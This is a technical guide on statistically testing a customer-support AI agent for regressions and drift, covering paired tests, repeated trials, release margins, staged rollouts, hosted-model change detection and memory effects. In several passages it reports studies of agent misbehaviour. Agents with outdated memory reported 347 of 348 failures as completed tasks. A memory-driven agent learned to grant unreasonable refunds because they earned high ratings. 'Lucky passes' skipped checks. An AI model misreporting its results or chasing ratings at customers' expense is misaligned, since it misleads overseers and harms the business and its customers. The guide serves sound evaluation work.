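The approved agent passes 360 of the shop's 400 cases. Developers then shorten its prompt, and the new version passes 352. The two-point drop could be a regression, or it could be the normal variation of an unchanged agent. The team can't tell from the two totals, so it has to look at which cases had different results.

### Counting the cases that changed

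Two quite different results would give the same totals:

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 340 | 351 |
| Both versions fail | 28 | 39 |
| New failures | 20 | 9 |
| New passes | 12 | 1 |
| p-value | 0.22 | 0.02 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the changed cases. If the new version is no better or worse overall, a changed case is as likely to be a new pass as a new failure, like a coin toss. With b new failures and c new passes, where b is the larger, the p-value is

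p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

The chance of at least 20 heads in 32 tosses is 0.108, so the two-sided p is about 0.22 for result A. For result B, 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses have at least nine heads, so p is about 0.02. Chance often produces a split of 20 to 12, but rarely one of 9 to 1.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. On n cases, its standard error is

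SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n

This gives 1.4 points for result A and 0.8 for result B. If the team treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of cases, it would get 2.2 points for each result.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have damaged it. This version tests only for harm, which halves the p-values above. When they ran one model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its results on about 25,000 questions changed. Two compressed versions of the model each changed about 9% of the results, but only one was less accurate. Many changed results are therefore a sign of harm only if most of them changed for the worse. The damaged version's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which a rule of ignoring drops below two points would have missed. Detecting a 0.3-point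 drop in a larger model took about 20,000 questions.

### Why one trial per case isn't enough

Agents vary more than this from run to run. In the shop's baseline, 80 cases pass only three times out of four. If the team reran the approved agent, each of these cases would have a 37.5% chance of changing (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), so about 30 results would change. The 32 changes in result A are about what an unchanged agent would produce.

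In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different solutions. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one agent scored from 0 to 0.68 out of 1 on the same task over three runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

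The remedy is to run each case several times with both versions, calculate the difference in pass rates for each case, and average those differences. For the shop, this gives:

| Trials per case with each version | Standard error of the difference | Smallest drop the team would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 15 | 0.35 points | 1.0 points |

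The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, which assumes a test at the usual 5% level. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found similar gains on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs to between 2 and 4.

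Running all 400 cases 15 times takes 6,000 trials, but most of them would add little. The 320 steady cases contribute almost no variation, so the team can run those twice and the 80 unsteady ones 15 times, which takes 1,840 trials. It should still count each case equally in the average. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. On one benchmark, they dropped the 5,604 of 12,032 questions whose results never changed in ten runs, and the remaining questions captured 86% to 89% of the changes that compression caused. This suits compression, where the likely damage is small numerical errors. A new prompt can break a case that has always passed, so the team shouldn't drop any cases before a release.

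As Bhardwaj points out, the team can reuse saved trials of the approved version and run only the new one. But if the payment tool has changed since then, the team would blame the new version for the tool's faults. Rerunning some of the approved version's trials at the same time guards against this.

### Repeated trials are not extra cases

Suppose each case gets five trials, and the new version fails every trial of eight cases that the old version always passed, but passes every trial of three that the old version always failed. Counting by trial gives 40 new failures against 15 new passes, with p about 0.001, while counting by case gives eight against three, with p about 0.23. The p-value from counting trials is misleading as evidence about customers' requests in general, because all 55 changes come from 11 cases.

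Each of the eight broken cases went from five passes to five failures, which is a real change, and somebody should read those transcripts whatever the p-value. The p-value of 0.23 means only that the results on this set don't show whether the agent has become worse at requests like these overall.

Paraphrases of one question need the same care, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to estimate uncertainty. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors from typical language model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

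### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated trials: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k, the probability that all k pass. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of its trials. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

pass@k makes sense for a coding tool that can try three solutions and keep the one that works. The shop's customers can't pick the best of three replies, so pass^k is the better measure of whether the agent treats three people with the same request alike. The team should calculate it for each case and then average. If every case passes 75% of the time, pass^3 is 42%, but if three-quarters of the cases always pass and the rest never do, it is 75%. The ordinary pass rate is the same for both agents.

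With n trials of a case and c passes, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only passes. Four passes out of five give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the 80% pass rate gives 51%, but this shortcut is too high on average.

Requiring every case to pass before release amounts to a pass^k rule. If 100 independent cases each pass 99% of the time, all of them pass in 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the rule would block an unchanged agent 63% of the time. Teams tend to respond by rerunning the tests until everything passes, which weakens the rule. If they allow up to three runs, an agent whose pass rate on each case had fallen to 98% would pass 35% of the time.

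It's better to allow some failures and run more trials. With five trials of each case and a limit of ten failures in 500, the shop would block the unchanged agent less than 2% of the time, and an agent whose pass rate had fallen to 95% would almost never pass the check.

### Setting a margin

A high p-value doesn't show that a new version is safe, because a test with too few cases can miss even a large drop in performance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates the risk for a version that is actually 20 points worse, when the team tolerates a drop of 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A team that releases unless the test detects a drop of more than 5 points would release this version 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% if it releases only when the test rules out such a drop.

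The stricter rule is a non-inferiority test. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the largest drop it can accept. It releases the new version only if the whole confidence interval for the change in score lies above that drop. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the margin to something concrete instead of a round number. For the shop, a drop of one point on refunds means about 50 more mishandled requests a week, so the product owner can decide whether a cheaper model is worth that increase.

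Intervals that cross the margin are inconclusive. With a margin of one point, the shop might see:

| Result | Change, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Result A, one trial per case | −2.0 (−4.8 to +0.8) | Inconclusive |
| Result B, one trial per case | −2.0 (−3.5 to −0.5) | Worse, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| Five trials per case | +0.3 (−0.9 to +1.5) | Pass |
| Five trials per case | −3.0 (−4.2 to −1.8) | Fail |

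There may be too little data to establish a small margin. *CoVeR* (2026), a paper on making search agents cheaper, established a two-point margin on all its datasets, but on one of them its test couldn't reliably detect a one-point difference, so the smaller margin remained unresolved. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses two points, the smallest margin its paired comparisons could support, but advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review. The shop would then need more trials for fraud than for order tracking.

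Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, a framework for regression tests of agents, also has pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts, and sends inconclusive ones to a person. In one example, an agent needs a pass rate of at least 85%. An agent that passes 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions is weaker. It passes a new version if the test finds no significant drop and had enough trials to detect one, but this does not rule out a drop. Its tests also treat the two sets of results as independent, so they lose the benefit of pairing.

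When more trials don't show whether the new version is worse, the sensible default depends on why the shop wants the change. It can keep the old prompt if the new one merely reads better. If the supplier is about to withdraw the old model, the shop may have to accept more uncertainty about the new one.

### Several slices at once

The 20 new failures and 12 new passes in result A could hide a serious problem. Suppose eight of the failures and none of the passes are suspected-fraud cases. The other three slices together then have 12 of each and show no net change, but the p-value for fraud alone is 0.008.

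Testing more slices produces more false alarms. If each slice has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19% with four slices and 64% with 20. AgentAssay uses the Holm correction to account for this. With four slices, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4 (0.0125), the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The fraud result remains significant because its p-value of 0.008 is below 0.0125.

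Another solution, from Kübler and colleagues, is to combine the results in three ways and raise an alarm if any of them is significant. Pooling every changed case works best when the damage is spread out, and testing the largest standardised drop works best when the damage affects one group. Fisher's method of combining p-values falls between the two.

These corrections make it harder to declare a slice worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* warns that a team that releases whenever it finds no harm will therefore release more bad versions. Requiring every slice to pass its own non-inferiority test avoids this problem, but good versions will fail more often. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing in each of four slices, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Wider margins for the less important slices let more good versions pass.

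### Stopping early

Checking the results after each of five batches of trials, and stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks.

AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad agent than a good one. If a good agent passes 90% of trials and a bad one 80%, each pass changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.69. One failure therefore cancels about six passes. With a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one, the test accepts the agent when the score reaches −2.25 and rejects it at +2.89. This takes about 55 trials on average for either agent, roughly half as many as a test of fixed size. The cases should run in random order, because a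 batch of hard fraud cases at the start could make the test reject a good agent.

Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction, from 100 trials to 22. But every agent in that experiment passed every trial, so the score fell at a constant rate and the test always stopped at about the same point. The shop should expect a smaller reduction.

### Forbidden actions

Average quality shouldn't decide whether a version that does something dangerous can go live. If the new agent changes one customer's email address without a code in 2,000 trials, its pass rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. One such case, compared with none for the approved version, is not enough to show that the two versions differ, but it does prove that the new agent can do it.

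The shop should therefore count each forbidden action separately and set a fixed limit for it. If the limit is 1%, the shop needs 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with one failure, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the limit. Even a large change in a rare behaviour takes many trials to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful late refunds from 3% to 6%, the shop would need about 750 independent trials with each version.

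If the grader reports any forbidden action, the release should stop until someone has read the transcript, because the grader is sometimes wrong. If the agent did take the action, the best response is often to have the software block it, as with refunds above $200 that lack approval. The block is ordinary code, so the team can reasonably require that it pass every test.

### Behavioural fingerprints

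Some changes in an agent's behaviour don't affect its pass rate. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs of coding agents and found that 10.7% of the successful ones were "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, broke and repaired its own work, or skipped checks. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. At the shop, an agent that calls the refund tool four times before the call succeeds may pass the case and still be close to failing.

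AgentAssay looks for such changes by turning each transcript into a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the trial cost. It then compares the average fingerprints of two versions using Hotelling's T² test. This works like a t-test on several measures at once, and accounts for how much each measure normally varies and how the measures correlate.

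Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks for $227. In a comparison of test methods that used four of the models, fingerprints detected a change 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper). Pass rates never did, because they stayed at 100% throughout. Bhardwaj had not yet made any agent worse on purpose, so it is hard to say which detections were correct. The advertised saving of 100% comes from analysing saved traces, which a new version doesn't have, so it is also less useful than it sounds.

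A fingerprint can't show whether a change is for the better. If the new version reads the policy before every refund, its fingerprint changes, but its work may improve. The shop could use fingerprints to choose which transcripts to read, but shouldn't block a release because a fingerprint changed. Before using the method, it should test it on two batches from the approved agent, where about 5% of comparisons should raise an alarm, and then on an agent with a tool deliberately removed.

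### Choosing which cases to rerun

*CASPER* tries to find regressions without rerunning the whole set. It measures ten signals in the old version's logs, such as the share of turns spent on testing, and groups cases with similar signals and results into slices of 5 to 19 cases. After a change, it runs one to four cases from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse.

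The researchers tested this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with two model changes and two prompt changes. They measured the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened slices found against the share of slices checked. *CASPER* scored 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order, and it did better in all 16 comparisons.

Random order is a weak baseline, though. A fairer one would rank slices by the number of new failures in the same sample. The researchers also reported the best of 12 variants for each comparison, and counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure, so some of those slices had probably got worse only by chance. The success rate fell from 56.4% to 50.6% after one prompt change, which mainly reworded the instructions for submitting an answer. That is a drop of 5.8 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of up to 6.0 points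 between runs of an unchanged agent on the same benchmark.

The other prompt change raised the success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet 12 of 60 slices still got worse. The shop hardly needs *CASPER* to find such slices, because one run of all 400 of its cases costs perhaps $25. Testing four cases from each of 52 slices would already take 208 trials, more than half of a full run. The method is more useful for coding agents, which can cost dollars per trial, and for quick checks of small edits before a full run.

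### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Live from | Ended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce long waits | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
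| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| A prompt limiting final replies to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The tests detected the first problem. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted that trade-off. Users preferred to wait, so Anthropic had misjudged how large a drop in intelligence was acceptable.

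The bug in the second change got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. Extra trials of ordinary sessions would not have helped, so a test suite needs a case in which someone leaves a session and comes back to it.

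Anthropic tested the word limits internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the tests it ran. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or an interval. If the shop's agent became three points worse, a single run of 400 cases would detect it only about 60% of the time. The shop also prefers replies under 120 words, so it could easily make the same mistake by turning that preference into a strict instruction.

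The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, run broad tests on each model for every system prompt change, and measure the effect of individual lines in the prompt. It will also gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence, with soak periods in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

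### From a change to a full release

The shop needs a list of changes that trigger a test. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) names new model versions, prompt templates, search systems and the documents they search, all of which can alter behaviour without any change to the main application's code. The shop's list should also include tools, settings such as reasoning effort, and the software that manages the conversation history. If possible, the team should release one change at a time, so that it knows which one to undo.

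A release could then go through these stages:

| Stage | What the team checks | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test | One trial of every case | A case that always passed now fails again on a rerun |
| Full comparison | Repeated trials, each slice against its margin, forbidden actions | A failed margin or any forbidden action; a person reviews inconclusive results |
| Staff use | The exact version customers will get, including sessions resumed the next day | Any serious fault |
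| 5% of customers for a week | Forbidden actions, crashes, escalations | A forbidden action, or escalations up by three points |
| 25% for a week | The same, plus refusals, cost and time to reply | Escalations up by 1.5 points |
| All customers | The same, with the old version ready to return | A limit set in advance |

In the live stages, the shop should assign customers to versions at random and compare the two groups over the same days. A comparison with last week could easily mislead, because the escalation rate varies even when the agent stays the same. Each customer should stay with one version, because someone who returns to an unfinished conversation would otherwise switch agents halfway through.

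The early stages can catch only large problems. In a week, 5% of customers produce about 500 sessions, enough to detect a rise in escalations of about three percentage points. With 25% of customers, the shop can detect a rise of about 1.5 points. Only about ten of the 500 sessions involve suspected fraud, so a first week without visible problems provides almost no evidence about how the new version handles fraud, and the shop has to rely on the golden set for those cases.

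To return to the old version quickly, the team has to keep its model, prompt, tools and settings together as one package and practise restoring it. The package won't run if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the team should finish the rollout while that model is still available. Before the rollout starts, the team should write down how bad the results must be for it to go back, since a team that has spent a month on a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad first week.

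Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. If the new version has paid wrongful refunds or changed addresses without a code, the team needs a list of the affected sessions so that staff can contact those customers. A separate switch for the refund tool is also useful, because it lets the shop stop refunds within seconds while the agent keeps answering questions about parcels.

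## Noticing when the set no longer matches live use

Suppose the new version reaches all customers and the team leaves it alone for three months. Then complaints double. Something has changed, and there are five places to look:

| What changed | Example at the shop | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| The requests | A fraud ring discovers the shop | The cases are still correct but no longer represent a normal week |
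| The right answer to a request | Fraudsters start inventing courier claim numbers, which only honest customers used to quote | Some cases expect the wrong action |
| The agent or its hosted model | The supplier alters the model behind an unchanged name | Old scores don't describe today's agent |
| Tools and data | The refund tool starts taking amounts in cents instead of dollars | The sandbox still imitates the old tool |
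| The graders | The model behind an LLM judge becomes stricter | Scores fall although the agent behaves as before |

A hosted model is one that a supplier runs on its own computers, so the shop can't inspect it or stop it from changing.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians divide changes in the requests and their right answers into three types. Let x be a request and y the right action.

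In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, P(y | x), doesn't. For example, more customers ask where their parcels are before Christmas, but the correct answer to each question is the same as it was in June. Reweighting the examples in the golden set may then be enough.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. For example, fraud might rise from 2% to 10% of sessions while fraudsters keep writing the same kinds of message. Suppose 30% of fraudulent sessions and 1% of honest ones ask for a replacement at a new address. By Bayes' rule, such a request is fraudulent 38% of the time when fraud makes up 2% of sessions, and 77% of the time when it makes up 10%. The shop may need to refer more of these requests to its fraud team, even though their wording hasn't changed.

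In concept drift, the right answer to the same kind of request changes. For example, a courier claim number used to be a sign that the customer was honest, but no longer is. Reweighting the cases can't fix this, so an expert has to relabel the affected ones. A deliberate policy change has a similar effect, but the shop knows when it happened.

### Three tests for a change in requests

The simplest test counts sessions in each slice and compares the counts with what the old shares predict:

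χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected

Suppose that in a week of 10,000 sessions, suspected fraud rises from 200 to 1,000, refund requests fall from 5,000 to 4,500, and order tracking falls from 3,500 to 3,200. The chi-squared statistic is about 3,276, while chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. With this many sessions, the test is almost too sensitive. Moving just 150 sessions from tracking to refunds in the original counts gives 10.9, although the expected score would change by less than 0.05 percentage points. Because traffic varies from week to week, the team should also check whether the new shares fall outside the range of recent months. Requests that fit no slice need their own category, or the software will force them into an existing one.

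Counts can't show changes within a slice, such as a new reason for wanting a refund. A classifier can:

1. Take 1,000 sessions from the baseline period and 1,000 from last week, and remove dates and other obvious clues to the period.
2. Train a simple model on half of each group to tell old sessions from new ones.
3. Test it on the other half. It should be right about 50% of the time if nothing has changed, so with 1,000 test sessions an accuracy above about 53% suggests drift.
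4. Read the sessions that the model most confidently labelled as new.

The final step makes this method especially useful, because it shows the team what customers have started asking.

A kernel two-sample test needs no training. Software first turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that messages with similar meanings lie close together. A formula called a kernel then scores the similarity of each pair, for example from 0 to 1. The test combines three averages into the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

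MMD² = similarity among old messages + similarity among new messages − 2 × similarity between old and new

If the averages are 0.42, 0.46 and 0.40, MMD² is 0.08. To see whether that is large, the team pools all the messages, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates MMD². It does this 1,000 times and reports drift if the original value is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also uses 1,000 permutations to set a threshold, and compares a moving window of recent inputs with a fixed reference sample.

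The kernel test evaluates a whole batch of messages, so it can detect a pattern that isn't visible in any single message. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses this to look for attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries that each seem plausible. A fraud ring's messages might look just as ordinary when read one at a time.

None of these tests can show that the agent has got worse. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts shift over time, between groups of users and between places, so a shop that starts selling abroad should expect an alarm. If order tracking grew from 35% to 45% of sessions and refund requests shrank to 40%, the expected score would actually rise slightly, because the agent scores highest on tracking. The agent can also get worse while the requests stay the same.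 An alarm is therefore a reason to grade some recent sessions before anyone changes the agent.

### Reweighting after a change in traffic

When only the mix of slices has changed, the team can estimate the new score without running any trials. Take the pass rates from the shop's first weighted sample:

| Slice | Pass rate | Old share | New share | Old failures a week | New failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
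| Refund requests | 95% | 50% | 45% | 250 | 225 |
| Order tracking | 98% | 35% | 32% | 70 | 64 |
| Account changes | 90% | 13% | 13% | 130 | 130 |
| Suspected fraud | 70% | 2% | 10% | 60 | 300 |

The old shares give 94.9%. The new ones give

0.45 × 95% + 0.32 × 98% + 0.13 × 90% + 0.10 × 70% = 92.8%

The expected score falls by 2.1 points with no change in the agent, and the shop has about 210 more failures a week. If the team compared only the overall scores, it might blame the latest prompt. It should report the score with both the old and new weights for a while. A fall under the old weights means the pass rates have changed.

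This calculation assumes that the new fraud sessions are about as hard as the old ones. Suppose the 800 extra sessions involve an unfamiliar scam that the agent handles correctly only 40% of the time. The pass rate for the slice would then be 46%, and the overall score 90.4%. The team needs to grade some of the new sessions to check whether they are harder.

Weights can't help at all when the set has no cases of some kind of request. Suppose the shop launches a coffee subscription, and 5% of sessions are soon about cancelling it. If the other sessions keep their old mix, the expected score is

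0.95 × 94.9% + 0.05 × p

where p is the unknown pass rate for cancellations. The result could be anywhere from 90.2% to 95.2%, and no choice of weights narrows the range. Even 20 cases would help a lot. If the agent passed 14 of them, the estimate would be 93.7%, and the uncertainty about cancellations would add only about half a point to the standard error.

### Finding the component that changed

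The best preparation is to keep a frozen configuration, which is a saved copy of the approved agent's prompt, software and settings, together with the sandbox tools, data and clock. The team can run it every week on the same 50 cases, five times each. The shop controls everything in this setup except the hosted model, so a difference larger than the normal variation between runs suggests the supplier has changed something. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) uses the same rule to detect drift after a change of model.

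If live results get worse, the team can work through the components in this order, changing one at a time:

1. **Graders.** Grade saved transcripts again. Since the transcripts are the same, any change in the pass rate beyond the judge's usual inconsistency comes from the graders. Saved human labels show which verdicts are right.
2. **Hosted model.** Run the frozen configuration and grade its old and new transcripts with the same grader.
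3. **Tools and data.** Keep the frozen agent, but give it the current tools and a fresh copy of the data.
4. **The agent.** Replace the old prompt and software with the current ones, then add any stored memory.
5. **Requests.** Run the current agent on randomly chosen recent sessions and compare each slice with the older cases.
6. **Right answers.** Ask an expert to label recent sessions and some old cases without seeing the earlier labels.

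The graders need checking first because every later step relies on them. An LLM judge may also run on a hosted model, possibly the same one as the agent, so one change by the supplier can affect both.

Two components may also fail only when combined, such as a new prompt and a new refund tool. Once the team suspects a component, it should restore the old version of that component in the current system and check whether the problem disappears.

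Ruling out a component quickly can save a lot of work. When users complained about Claude Code in early 2026, Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected. That left the software and settings around the model, where Anthropic eventually found all three causes.

### Undisclosed changes in hosted models

An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking them whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its reasoning and called almost every number composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so answering "composite" every time would score 50%. The versions were openly dated, so the study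 shows that updates can change behaviour a lot, but not that a supplier altered a fixed version.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored models that were supposed to stay the same. They repeatedly sent the letter "x" and requested one token (a word or piece of a word) and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Their test averages each token's log probability over two batches of requests from different times and measures the typical gap between the averages. It then shuffles the requests between batches to see how often chance produces a gap as large.

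The researchers followed 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular supplier, for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Their threshold for this live monitoring was a strict 12 standard deviations above each endpoint's recent average. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host. No supplier confirmed a specific change. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

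*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied as most likely, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find them, it sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers vary. It then samples these prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. Each later check takes three samples from each of five prompts.

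Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One of the changes matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The shop's unsteady cases might be useful for a similar reason, since a change that doesn't affect a steady case's results can still shift the pass rate of a case that passes half the time.

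These tests can detect even a single step of further training, which customers may never notice. They also can't show what changed. The shop could run one daily as a cheap alarm, then use the frozen configuration to test whether refunds and fraud checks still work.

A dated model name doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, made 69,600 identical requests over two months under six OpenAI model names. OpenAI's replies included a fingerprint that is supposed to identify the system configuration. The four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each. This doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed, since a different fingerprint might only reflect a change of hardware or serving software.

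Evidence that a dated model version's behaviour changed is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 after a month. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. That difference could easily be ordinary randomness.

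If the supplier changes the model, the old baseline may no longer be valid. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that continuing to use it can cause false alarms or false reassurance, and recommends suspending the agent until the team has built a new one. Suspending a support agent could do more harm than the update, so the shop can instead rerun the whole golden set straight away and switch off the refund tool if the agent takes a forbidden action.

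### Agents whose memory changes them

Some agents save notes about customers or past tasks and read them in later sessions, so their behaviour can change without a new release. A golden set that starts every trial with an empty memory will miss these changes.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its earlier actions and ratings. They tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This is one simulation with few test requests, but the same could plausibly happen to the shop's agent if it saw customers' ratings.

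In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 invented histories. The models never behaved unsafely without memory, but with it they behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling them to treat memories only as references reduced this to 51.4%, so the instruction alone is not enough to prevent unsafe behaviour.

An agent's memory can also cause it to fail when a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule a meeting using a field called "attendees", then renamed the field "guests". The new name was in the tool's description, but agents often repeated the old one. When they did, the calendar accepted the call and saved a meeting with nobody invited.

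The researchers tested six models on several such changes. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with up-to-date experience and 23% with outdated experience. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time, and they reported 347 of 348 failures as completed tasks. At the shop, an agent that remembers entering "140" for a $140 refund might refund $1.40 once the tool expects cents.

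Tests need to use memories that the agent wrote itself. Xu and colleagues found that when invented histories included a step where the agent checked its work, the agent copied that step, which hid most of the problem. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the saved result after each action helped, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

Even accurate, harmless memories can influence decisions they are irrelevant to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about users' personal habits, then unrelated professional tasks. For example, a user's habit of skimming novels could lead an agent to choose a quick data check over a thorough one. Notes like these worsened 38% to 83% of the important tool settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers searched for scenarios that caused large effects,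 so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

The shop can easily copy their design by running the same cases with no memory, with neutral notes, and with notes from live sessions that have had personal details replaced. If only the live notes cause failures, the team can look for the note responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent to the moment before an action, neutralises one memory, and lets both the original and altered versions continue. With five memories, each round of comparisons takes five altered runs plus the original, which is too slow while a customer waits but fine for an investigation.

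The notes may also be missing or out of date. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran more than 400 simulations of 50 to 200 sessions and separated four problems: summaries lose details, the agent retrieves similar notes instead of the right one, old facts remain after an update, and maintenance such as a change of model damages the memory. To find the cause of a wrong answer, they first give the agent the relevant notes from its own memory. If that fixes the answer, the agent had failed to find those notes. If it doesn't, they supply the original conversation. If the answer is then correct, the agent had saved the information badly. Otherwise, it can't use the information even when given it.

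Zhu and colleagues also found that direct questions make an agent's memory look more reliable than it is. An agent may give the right address when asked for it, but use an old one when a customer says "send it to my usual place". The shop should test memory with tasks that require the agent to act on what it remembers.

### When to add and retire cases

Regular reviews catch slow changes, while alarms catch sudden ones. A possible schedule for the shop is:

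| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Every month | Label 50 randomly chosen recent sessions and look for requests the set doesn't cover |
| Every quarter | Update the weights, replace the oldest random cases and check that the rest are still valid |
| A slice leaves its usual range for two weeks | Reweight the score and grade 50 recent sessions from that slice |
| More than 1% of sessions fit no slice | Read them and write at least 20 cases for any new kind of request |
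| A tool or hosted model changes | Update the sandbox if necessary and rerun the whole set |
| A serious live failure | Add a case and a close relative where the agent should act differently |

The thresholds are starting points, and the shop should adjust them if they raise too many false alarms. The random sessions are necessary because alarms and complaints miss some problems. If a new kind of request appears in 2% of sessions, a month's sample of 50 random sessions has a 64% chance of including at least one. Over three months, the chance rises to 95%.

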